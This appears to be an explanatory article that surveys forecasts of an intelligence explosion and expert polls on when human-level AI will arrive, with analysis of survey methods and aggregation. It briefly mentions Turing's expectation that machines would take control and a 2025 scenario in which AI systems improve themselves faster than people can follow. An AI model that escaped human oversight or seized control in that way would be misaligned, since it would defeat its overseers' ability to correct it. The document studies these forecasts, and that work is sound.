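# Are Singularity Forecasts Marginal Among Researchers? The Evidence and How to Measure It

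## The forecasts in dispute and what "marginal" can mean

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point after which machine-driven technological change becomes too fast or too deep for people to foresee. Most versions of the idea rest on an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, compressing years of progress into months or less. Since the 1960s, a small group of writers has forecast such an event, often with a date. Critics have called the forecasts fringe, while defenders say many AI researchers quietly share them. The dispute is hard to settle partly because the two sides tend to be talking about different claims and researchers, and sometimes different decades.

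### The writers and their dates

The standard argument comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing during the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and people would soon fall far behind. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the first of these machines within the twentieth century. That date has passed, but his guess that the machine would use vast artificial neural circuitry has held up well. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the worry about such machines back to Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers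 before long and take control.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, made "the Singularity" the usual name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he told a NASA-sponsored symposium that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Aware of the complaint that AI enthusiasts had already been promising this for thirty years, he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, a window that is still open. He based the forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he counted several routes besides AI, including computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological enhancement of the brain. He also acknowledged that if single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, the computers of 1993 might fall short of the brain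 by ten orders of magnitude, and the runaway growth in intelligence might never start.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil described the Singularity rather differently, as a period, driven by a general law of exponential progress, in which people merge with their technology. He expected machines to pass for human in conversation by 2029 and put the Singularity at 2045. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, reconstructed the arithmetic behind the later date. Kurzweil put the processing power of all living human brains at about 10²⁶ calculations per second and expected a thousand dollars to buy that much by the mid-2040s. With a trillion dollars a year going into computers, each year's new hardware would then have a billion times the capacity of all humanity. AI Impacts could find no reason for the threshold to be a billion,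 given that on Kurzweil's own figures yearly production would match humanity's capacity in the early 2030s. Kurzweil kept both dates in a Science Friday interview, *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024).

Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed with Kurzweil about dates and hardware. The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, wrote that it did not know when an intelligence explosion would occur and suspected that AI was mainly a software problem in need of new insight. Yudkowsky describes the mechanism in economic terms. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) summarizes his definition of an explosion as a process in which effort put into improving thinking speeds up the returns on further effort. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also avoided naming a year in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).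 He gave human-level machine intelligence a fair chance of arriving by mid-century, but allowed that it might come much sooner or much later. He thought that superintelligence, a system much better than the best people in practically every field, might follow fairly soon after.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, is the most recent and most specific of the six forecasts. It places the entire transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within one calendar year. As Field and colleagues describe it, AI systems start 2027 doing research tasks under human direction, then run open-ended research programmes by themselves, and finally improve themselves faster than people can follow.

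These writers disagree about the date, whether hardware or software matters most, and whether the result would be welcome. Anyone who asks researchers whether they believe in "the singularity" should specify which writer's version the question refers to.

### How the feedback loop works

People improve AI today in two ways. They use more computing power, or they find better software, which in this context covers algorithms, training methods, data and everything else that is not a chip. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works through what happens if the chips stay fixed and AI systems take over the software research. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The loop runs like this:

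1. A company builds an AI system that can do every task in AI software research.
2. It runs the system in bulk. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so by Forethought's estimate the hardware that trained a leading model in 2025 could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies.
3. The copies find software improvements, and the same chips can now run more copies, or more capable ones.
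4. This larger workforce looks for the next improvement, and the cycle starts again.

Researchers find the easy improvements first, which works against the loop. Forethought illustrates the two effects with a toy model in which each AI researcher writes one paper a month and a certain number of papers doubles the efficiency of the software. Each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Whether progress speeds up depends on how quickly the number of papers needed for the next doubling grows.

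| Doubling of software | Researchers at work | Papers needed if progress fades | Months taken | Papers needed if progress explodes | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

If each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last, growth is steadily exponential. If it needs three times as many, the doubled workforce cannot keep up and progress slows. If it needs only one and a half times as many, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. The total time is then finite, and in theory the software becomes infinitely good after eight months, though in reality some physical limit would prevent this.

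A single formula captures all of this. Let *S* be the level of the software, meaning the amount of useful thinking that a fixed stock of chips delivers. Let *r* be the number of times *S* doubles whenever the total research effort so far doubles, so that *S* rises as effort to the power *r*. If AI systems do the research, effort accumulates at a rate proportional to *S*. It follows that

growth rate of *S* = *k* × *S*^(1 − 1/*r*)

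where *k* is a constant that sets the starting speed. If *r* is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth gets faster as the software improves. If *r* is below 1, the exponent is negative and growth fades. At *r* = 1 the exponent is zero and the growth rate never changes.

Progress can be dramatic even when each doubling takes longer than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. Forethought calculates that with *r* at 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, for a roughly thirtyfold improvement in a bit under a year. With *r* at 3, the next three take 19 days, 12 days and fewer than 8. A researcher who expects diminishing returns to win in the end may therefore still expect a year of dramatic change first, and a survey question that offers only "explosion" or "no explosion" will not capture that view well.

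Nobody has measured *r* for AI systems doing the research, so the estimates come from data on human researchers. Epoch, a group that tracks AI trends, compared gains in image-recognition software with the growing number of people in the field and got a central estimate of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. For computer chess it got 0.8. These estimates fall on both sides of 1, the value above which progress would accelerate. Accordingly, even *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), which models the explosion in detail, gives only about even odds that its best-known form, the software loop alone, would produce accelerating progress. The odds rise to about 75% if AI also designs better chips, and to about 90% if robots build the chip factories too. These loops would be slower, since a new factory takes years and training a new model takes about three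 months. All of these odds leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles.

Sceptics need not dispute *r*, because they can instead dispute the formula's assumption that AI has taken over all of the research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop at which several participants' disagreements came down to that assumption. One alternative model uses Amdahl's law from computer science, under which the part of a job that nobody can speed up limits the whole. If AI does nine tenths of the research instantly and people do the last tenth at their old pace, the research as a whole goes only ten times faster. In another model, progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so research may go very fast while people stay central to it. The workshop also found that evidence settles less than one would hope, because when AI cannot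 yet do a task, one camp sees a lasting bottleneck while the other expects AI to do the task soon and speed up research further.

### Four claims that travel together

Debates about the singularity run together at least four propositions:

- An intelligence explosion is possible.
- An intelligence explosion is more likely than not.
- It will come by a stated year.
- It deserves priority now, in research or in policy.

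The possibility claim is the weakest. It requires little more than believing that machines could in principle do AI research and that *r* might exceed 1. The likelihood claim requires a probability above one half, and the date claim adds a forecast of when AI will reach the stated level. The priority claim is a judgement about what to do, and it doesn't follow simply from the others. People who think an explosion improbable may still want governments to prepare, just as they insure houses that will probably never burn, while others may think it nearly certain but see nothing useful to do yet.

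A hypothetical professor of machine learning might accept that an intelligence explosion is possible because she sees no law of nature that prevents it. She gives a 40% chance that AI will fully automate AI research this century and, if that happens, a 25% chance that returns to research stay high enough to sustain runaway progress. Together these give a 10% chance, so she rejects the claim that an explosion is likely. She has no reason to name a year, and she would rather see the next grant go to work on the faults of systems already in use. It would be truthful for a defender of the singularity writers to report that she "accepts the possibility of an intelligence explosion" and for a critic to report that she "rejects the forecasts".

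Real groups split along the same lines. Kurzweil told Science Friday about a Stanford conference, held after he first published his 2029 date in 1999, where everybody agreed that machines would match human abilities but the average guess was a hundred years away. As he recalls it, attendees accepted the possibility but rejected his date, though they were discussing human-level AI rather than an explosion. Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe broadly agreed that explosion scenarios are possible and warrant preparation now, but disagreed widely about how likely they are. Most participants therefore shared the singularity writers' views on possibility and preparation, while on likelihood there was neither a majority for those writers nor a consensus against them.

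Some advocates have made these distinctions themselves. Muehlhauser (2012) separates three claims: that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that there is a good chance an intelligence explosion would follow it, and what is at stake. He also disowns several ideas that had become associated with the word "singularity". The second claim is conditional, which matters for reading any survey because a researcher can agree that human-level AI would probably set off an intelligence explosion while thinking that human-level AI itself is centuries off.

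### Ways to measure marginality

A claim is marginal when it has low standing within a research community. Standing can mean several things, and at least four measures of it are in use.

The most obvious is the share of researchers who hold the claim. Measuring that share requires deciding what counts as holding it. The imaginary professor's 10% would count as disbelief on a yes-or-no question and as a worrying level of belief on a question about risk. There is also no agreed share below which a view becomes marginal. One researcher in ten is a small minority, but in a field with tens of thousands of members, that is several thousand people.

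Another measure is attention, meaning how much researchers read, discuss and think about a claim, whatever they conclude. Toner and colleagues write that the idea of automated AI research with huge consequences is widespread among leading AI developers but "almost unheard of" in many other circles. A PhD student whom Field and colleagues interviewed in the summer of 2025 doubted that most AI researchers even think about the problem. People who have never considered a claim have not rejected it, but they will still answer a questionnaire about it, so it is easy to mistake low attention for rejection.

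"Marginal" can also describe the claim's place in journals, conferences and citations. Good wrote for a scholarly series, *Advances in Computers*. Vinge's essay appeared in NASA conference proceedings and in a magazine, and *AI 2027* and Forethought's work appeared on websites, outside the channels academics normally use to judge one another. In philosophy journals, David Chalmers has taken the argument seriously and David Thorstad has attacked it. Machine-learning conferences have begun to make room for it too. Field and colleagues note that ICML, one of the largest, scheduled a 2026 workshop on AI with recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to make a more capable successor that does the same in turn. This modest recognition shows that the organisers thought the topic respectable, but not how many attendees expect an intelligence explosion.

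Professional risk is the hardest of the four to observe. It covers what a researcher risks by holding a view openly, such as ridicule, a lost grant or a missed job offer. One academic told Field and colleagues that raising intelligence explosions at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a researcher at an AI company recalled that academics feared losing their funding over such talk. These two accounts, from a sample of 25, show that some researchers perceive a risk, but not how large or common it is.

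The measures can give opposite results. When it is risky to state a view publicly, many people may hold it privately while few publish it, so the literature understates how common it is. When a claim is notorious, critics may write about it at length, so it can gain attention and citations without gaining supporters. A result on one measure should not stand in for the others, and no result means much without the year it was measured.

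Influence is a fifth quantity, separate from the others because it concerns people outside the research community, namely funders, newspaper editors and legislators. Bostrom's reception shows how much influence and standing can differ. In 2015 The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* reported that Elon Musk and Bill Gates had both recommended his book, while many prominent AI researchers regarded his basic views as implausible or as a distraction. Kurzweil's date had reached the cover of TIME four years earlier. We can't tell from either fact how many researchers agreed. Influence may, however, affect the other measures later, because money pays for research posts, and the people in them publish papers on a topic that once looked eccentric. A later rise in publications might then reflect changes in researchers' views, in funding, or in both.

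A forecast can be marginal and still be true. Kurzweil attributes experts' doubts to "scientist's pessimism", the habit of being so absorbed in today's difficulties that they overlook how much better their tools will get. His example is the human genome. In 1990 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, and many doubted that anyone could finish within fifteen years, but the sequencers did. The example is fair, but Kurzweil selected it, and people are less eager to compile minority forecasts that failed. The strength of a headcount as evidence depends on whether the people counted were in a position to know.

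### Whose opinion counts

No group is obviously in that position for an intelligence explosion, because nobody has seen one. But different people know about different parts of the question.

Machine-learning researchers know what AI systems can do and which parts of research are hard to automate, but few have any training in forecasting. Staff at the leading companies see unreleased models and can watch their own work speed up. The outcome depends on *r* and the bottlenecks, which are closer to economists' expertise, since economists have studied for decades how research effort turns into technical progress. Philosophers can test whether each step of the argument follows from the last. Forecasters know how to handle uncertainty, especially superforecasters, who have a record of accurate probabilities in tournaments, but that record comes from questions that resolve within months or a few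 years.

Each group also has reasons to lean one way. Company participants told Field and colleagues that outsiders underrate AI because they have not watched it improve from the inside. Sceptics in the same study answered that the companies depend on investors and gain from exaggeration, and company researchers themselves mentioned that firm believers tend to leave universities for the companies. Academics described a culture in which people show competence by criticising. These claims may all be true, and if so, neither group's confidence can be taken at face value.

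The choice of experts can determine a poll's result. Vinge mentions a 1992 workshop whose participants generally agreed that minds can exist outside biology, but he notes that its title was "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks". The same effect is harder to see in larger samples. Suppose 80% of company researchers and 20% of academics hold some claim, and academics outnumber company researchers ten to one. Three polls could each be accurate for the group they cover and still disagree. A poll of everybody would show a minority of about 25% in favour, a poll with equal numbers from each side would show 50%, and a poll of only the people who build the largest models would show a large majority.

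The singularity writers are hard to place in any such scheme. Good was a statistician and Vinge taught mathematics. Kurzweil has worked on AI for about sixty years, mostly as an inventor and entrepreneur. Bostrom is a philosopher, Yudkowsky is self-taught, and Kokotajlo is a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI. Surveys most often recruit people who have recently published papers at machine-learning conferences, a method that would miss nearly all of these writers.

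## Surveys on when human-level AI will arrive

Pollsters have been asking AI researchers since the early 1970s when human-level AI will arrive, a longer polling record than for any other claim in the singularity debate. Almost all of these polls leave out the intelligence explosion. They can show how many researchers share Kurzweil's date of 2029 for machines that match people, but they bear only indirectly on his date of 2045 for the Singularity. Nearly every poll has also defined "human level" differently, so a date is of little use without its definition.

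### Polls before 2012

Donald Michie, a founder of AI research in Britain, asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years it would take computers to reach adult human intelligence. He published the answers in 1973, and *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints them. The figures are 0 for five years, 1 for ten, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. Müller and Bostrom label them as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are more likely head counts with five people missing. If so, 37 of the 62 expected human-level machines within fifty years, or by about 2022.

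A similar poll in 2006 gave very different results from Michie's. It was taken at AI@50, a Dartmouth College conference marking fifty years since the workshop that gave the field its name, and the audience included every living participant of that workshop. The organisers asked for the earliest date at which machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 19% said within fifty years, 41% said later than that, and 41% said never. "Every other aspect" is a stricter standard than Michie's, which accounts for some of the difference. Even so, it appears that a majority expected human-level AI within half a century in the early 1970s and only a minority did in 2006, a year after Kurzweil's book came out. Support for the idea among researchers has therefore not risen steadily over the decades.

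Two small polls followed at meetings of people already interested in general AI, so they are weak evidence about the wider field. Twenty-one attendees of one conference in 2009 gave even odds of a machine passing for human in conversation by 2040. Thirty-five attendees of another in 2011 gave a median date of 2050 for even odds of human-level AI.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom put the same questions to four groups. They avoided existing terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" because these would have linked the questionnaire to particular groups or opinions. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, assuming that science continued without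 major disruption. The years below are each group's median answers.

| Group | Answers | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
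| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The pooled figure of 2040 matches the figure for attendees of the conferences on general AI, who supplied 42% of the answers and were committed to building such systems. The most cited authors are a better guide to mainstream opinion. Their median was 2050, only ten years later, although 71 of the 100 did not reply and those who did may have been more interested in the subject. Müller and Bostrom had also organised or hosted the conferences where they recruited the first two groups, and their invitation mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence.

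They also left out anyone who ticked "never". This hardly affects the even-odds dates, for which only 7 people ticked it, but 28 people, or one in six, ticked it for the 90% chance. The dates in the last column are therefore too early.

Despite these faults, the poll is evidence that people other than enthusiasts also expected human-level AI by mid-century. Every group gave it at least even odds of arriving by 2050. Bostrom's forecast in *Superintelligence*, a fair chance by mid-century, was close to that of the most cited authors who replied.

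### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts invites everyone it can reach who has recently published at leading machine-learning venues. It began with two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 added three more conferences and a journal, which brought the invitation list to about 20,000 people. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to answer. AI Impacts also paid respondents and sent many reminders.

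It kept the name HLMI but made the definition stricter. In these surveys, HLMI arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They also had to judge whether such machines would be feasible, not whether anyone would have adopted them.

| Answers collected | Venues | Researchers | Response rate | Even odds of HLMI |
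|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| June to August 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
| October 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

In the 2016 round, which AI Impacts' researchers wrote up in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the forecast was a 50% chance of human-level AI within 45 years, or by about 2061. The date barely changed in the 2022 round. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) first reported it as 2059, and the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) revised it to 2060 after small changes to the code and data cleaning.

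The large change came over roughly the next fourteen months, which included the launch of ChatGPT. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the even-odds date moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The four new venues do not explain this, because researchers from the two original conferences held much the same opinions in 2023 as the full sample. Chance is also an unlikely explanation (*p* = 0.0001 among respondents who named years). Oddly, forecasts for particular tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, changed much less, moving an average of just one year closer across the 32 tasks in both surveys.

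AI Impacts published the results of its fourth survey round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, gives the details. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses in December 2024, received 2,052 replies, and discarded those from people it had invited by mistake. The even-odds date for HLMI was 2042. The opinions were 21 months old by the time they were published, and AI Impacts warns that the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues the survey draws on.

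Between 2016 and 2024, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. The 2042 date is more striking than its closeness to Müller and Bostrom's 2040 suggests, because a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people is much harder to build than one that matches a typical worker in most professions. A caution for all four rounds is that respondents gave dates more than fifty years later when AI Impacts asked about occupations instead of tasks.

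### How many answers become one date

No respondent has to have said "2047" for a survey to produce it. AI Impacts calculates the date from answers that come in two forms. Half of the respondents name the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The other half receive three fixed periods, of 10, 20 and 40 years, and give a probability for each. Either way, each person supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts then does the following:

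1. It fits a smooth rising curve to each person's three points, which gives that person a probability for every year, including years nobody asked about. The curve comes from a family called the gamma distribution.
2. For each year, it takes the average of everybody's probabilities. Those averages form a combined curve.
3. It reads off the year in which the combined curve reaches 50%.

Suppose there are only three respondents. Anna gives 1, 5 and 17 years for the 10%, 50% and 90% points. Ben gives 5, 30 and 100 years, and Carla gives 15, 100 and 330. All three sets of answers lie close to the simplest curve in the gamma family, for which the chance of HLMI within *t* years is

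*P*(*t*) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*)

where *m* is the number of years to even odds. That is 5 for Anna, 30 for Ben and 100 for Carla. Ben's chance of HLMI within ten years is therefore 1 − 2^(−10/30), or 21%.

| Years from now | Anna | Ben | Carla | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 11% | 3% | 21% |
| 10 | 75% | 21% | 7% | 34% |
| 22 | 95% | 40% | 14% | 50% |
| 30 | 98% | 50% | 19% | 56% |
| 100 | 100% | 90% | 50% | 80% |

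The combined curve reaches 50% after about 22 years, a date none of the three gave. Ben, who is in the middle, said 30 years, and the plain average of the three 50% dates is 45 years. The combined date is so early because Anna is so confident of an early arrival. Her forecast also raises the combined chance at five years to 21%, although Ben puts it at 11% and Carla at 3%. At 100 years, Carla's doubts keep the combined chance at 80%, below Ben's 90%.

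Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found the same pattern in the real answers from 2023. The average probability is above the median in the early years and below it in the late years. Singularity writers' dates mostly fall in the early years, so the published curve supports them somewhat more than the median would. Adamczewski does not conclude that the average is wrong, and has very little confidence that the median is an improvement.

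Averaging the years themselves would be useless because a few enormous answers dominate the average. Among respondents who named a year for a 90% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 50 years away and the average was about 457,000 years away. Fitting a curve to each respondent's answers distorts the result less. A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it cannot always pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance after 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski substituted curves that match every answer exactly, the combined result hardly changed.

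His main advice is to stop quoting a single year. The 2023 curve gives HLMI a 20% chance of arriving by 2031, a 50% chance by 2047 and an 80% chance by 2110. Quoting only 2047 suggests much more agreement than there was.

### Newer surveys

In 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a survey that asked whether scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought this unlikely or very unlikely. Critics of the singularity writers can fairly cite this result against anyone who expects larger models alone to produce AGI. It is weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, because the question did not include a date, and a researcher who thinks AGI needs new ideas may also expect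 those ideas soon.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a poll of 103 authors of AI papers, which the news site Cybernews conducted online in the first nine days of October 2026. The poll defined AGI fairly loosely, as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of the respondents, 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. Yet 52% said AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 19 people must have been in both groups. The sample is too small to be strong evidence by itself, since even a random sample of 103 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. It is, however, the most recent poll of researchers on the subject, and no earlier poll found anything close to two thirds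 of respondents placing AGI within five years or in the past.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a more careful survey, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and score predictions. Each month, the institute asks new questions of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. Returning to the same people makes it easier to tell whether the forecasts changed because people changed their minds or because different people answered. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

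The panel's definition of AGI is strict. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, and it may cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A system that surpassed the best mathematicians and programmers but made a mediocre judge or head teacher would not qualify. Panelists forecast when more than half of them will agree that such a system exists, so even a system that met every criterion would not count until then.

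The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

People are likely to quote the 2050 figure without the assumption attached to it. Multiplying the probabilities by 0.8 removes that assumption and gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% only around 2057. These figures are approximate because the institute took the median of each answer separately, but they show that quoting 2050 without the assumption makes the forecast several years too optimistic.

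LEAP also asked panelists to rate how much AI will matter by 2040, on a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised for comparing technologies. Experts gave a 35% chance that AI will rank with electricity, as a technology of the century, and a 24% chance that it will rank with agriculture, as a technology of the millennium. They gave an 11% chance that it will reach the top level, comparable to the rise of humans. Of the panel's forecasts, this one comes closest to the magnitude of change that singularity writers have in mind. Among experts who had also answered the question nine months earlier, the average rating rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 out of 10. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89.

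### Where the singularity writers' dates fall

Some AI company leaders now give dates about as early as the singularity writers do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, reports that in early 2026 some leaders of the most advanced AI laboratories expected AGI within one to four years (2027 to 2030). Prediction markets and models based on computing power mostly pointed to the 2030s. The latest large expert survey available for the review was from October 2023, and its estimate was 2047.

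The table compares the early dates with the two best-documented expert distributions. The LEAP column gives overall probabilities, which don't assume that AGI arrives this century.

| Year | Whose date | Chance of HLMI by then, AI Impacts, October 2023 | Chance of AGI by then, LEAP, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | *AI 2027* | 10% | below 20% |
| 2029 | Kurzweil, for human-level AI | between 10% and 20% | below 20% |
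| 2030 | Vinge's outer limit; the late end of the company leaders' range | just under 20% | below 20% |
| 2045 | Kurzweil, for the Singularity | just under 50% | about 30% |

Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI is eighteen years earlier than the even-odds date in the 2023 survey, so a critic could truthfully call it far outside the expert consensus. But respondents to the same survey put the chance of human-level AI by 2029 at better than one in ten, and few people would call a forecast with those odds fringe.

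These dates match the survey questions only loosely, though, and the comparison makes the bolder forecasts look better supported than they are. *AI 2027* predicts both human-level AI and superintelligence by the end of 2027, and the probability of both has to be lower than the 10% for HLMI alone. Kokotajlo moved his forecast later after publishing the scenario, but he has since returned to 2027. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as saying in the autumn of 2026 that the intelligence explosion looked set for 2027 "after all". The magazine adds that most people in AI safety, a community far more worried than the field as a whole, still thought the extreme dangers more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

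A combined chance of 10% or 20% could mean that every researcher slightly doubts the long timelines, or that a small group is sure of the short ones. The early dates would be marginal in different ways in the two cases, and the raw answers from 2023, which Adamczewski lays out, show some of each. Among the half of the sample who named years, the median respondent gave a 10% chance of HLMI within five years, by 2028, and at least 15% gave even odds of HLMI within seven years, by 2030. That half contained roughly 850 people, so well over a hundred published researchers had a central estimate about as early as Kurzweil's. Respondents who were given fixed periods were more cautious. Their median chance of HLMI within ten years was 10%, and at least 15% of them gave no chance, but at least another 15% gave 50% or higher.

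In late 2023, perhaps one in seven researchers thought human-level AI was more likely than not to arrive by about 2030. A typical researcher would have disagreed but not ruled it out. Later polls suggest that this minority has grown, though AI Impacts' own figures stop in December 2024 and nobody has repeated this exact comparison for 2026.

Like the researchers' "2047", the singularity writers' headline dates omit the spread in their forecasts. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, gives his in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He therefore thinks AGI is unlikely by the date in the scenario's title, though his 50% date is still 23 years earlier than the LEAP experts' 2057.

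Part of that gap comes from definitions. A system could do nine tenths of knowledge-work jobs, and so meet Alexander's test, years before it met the panel's test in every occupation. Nobody has measured how many of the 23 years this difference accounts for. Sarma and colleagues doubt that definitions explain everything, because people with similar training in the same organisation still reach very different dates from the same data.

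We also can't judge how accurate a forecast will be by how far its date is from the median. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the eighteen months up to October 2026 and found that AI experts had expected too little progress and company leaders slightly too much.

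## Surveys on whether an intelligence explosion is likely

Two researchers who both expect human-level AI in 2045 can disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will follow. One might think the machines would redesign themselves within months and far surpass people, while the other thinks they would take over the work people do now and progress would continue at much the same pace. A timeline survey would record the same answer from both. Few surveys have asked what would happen after human-level AI arrives, and the best evidence comes from three questions that AI Impacts has asked conference authors since 2016.

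### Whether researchers accept the argument

In the October 2023 round, 2,778 people took part, but none received more than one of the three questions, so each question has only about 300 answers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the wording. For the most direct question, respondents judged how likely this two-step argument was to be "broadly correct": if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technology, including AI itself, and in less than five years this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster.

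| Answer | Probability | Share of 299 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely | 81–100% | 9% |
| Likely | 61–80% | 20% |
| About even chance | 41–60% | 24% |
| Unlikely | 21–40% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 0–20% | 23% |

People often cite this result as showing that 53% of researchers think an intelligence explosion is at least 50% likely. That figure adds up the top three rows, but the middle row starts at 41%, so someone who chose it may have thought the argument more likely wrong than right. Only 29% clearly thought it likely, while 47% clearly thought it unlikely. With about 300 answers, that 18-point gap is too large to be due to chance.

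The share who would have said 50% or more is between 29% and 53%. For that share to be a majority, about seven in eight people in the middle row must have meant 50% or higher. That is possible, since many people take "about even chance" to mean exactly 50%, but someone who thinks the odds are exactly even doesn't think the argument is likely to be right.

Grace and colleagues correctly report the median answer as "even chance", but that label slightly overstates support for the argument. Because 47% of respondents chose a row below "even chance", the median falls only just inside it. If the answers within that row were spread evenly across its range, the median would be about 43%.

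Critics can also read too much into the table. Half of the respondents who considered the argument unlikely to be correct still gave it a 21% to 40% chance, and fewer than a quarter of all respondents put it at 20% or lower. These figures support Grace and colleagues' conclusion that the median participant did not expect an explosion but took the possibility seriously.

The question's wording also makes the result harder to interpret. Respondents judged what would follow if AI did nearly all research, and gave no opinion on whether it ever will. The hypothetical professor who gives an explosion a 10% chance overall would have answered 25% here, her estimate assuming full automation. The argument also states only that the loop "could" cause a tenfold speed-up, so a cautious reader might call it likely to be correct while thinking the speed-up itself improbable. Conversely, someone who expects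 progress to go five times faster would have had to reject the argument, despite expecting an upheaval. It is hard to know how these effects balance out, so the 29% is at best a rough guide to belief in an explosion.

### How soon superintelligence would follow

AI Impacts' other two questions avoid the word "could". Both tell respondents to assume that human-level AI (HLMI) will exist at some point.

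One question was about the chance that the worldwide rate of technological improvement would then rise dramatically, for example by a factor of ten. The 298 people who answered in 2023 gave a median chance of 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. The other question was about the chance of machines vastly better than humans at all professions, which is close to the usual meaning of superintelligence. The 282 people who answered it gave a median chance of 10% within two years and 60% within thirty.

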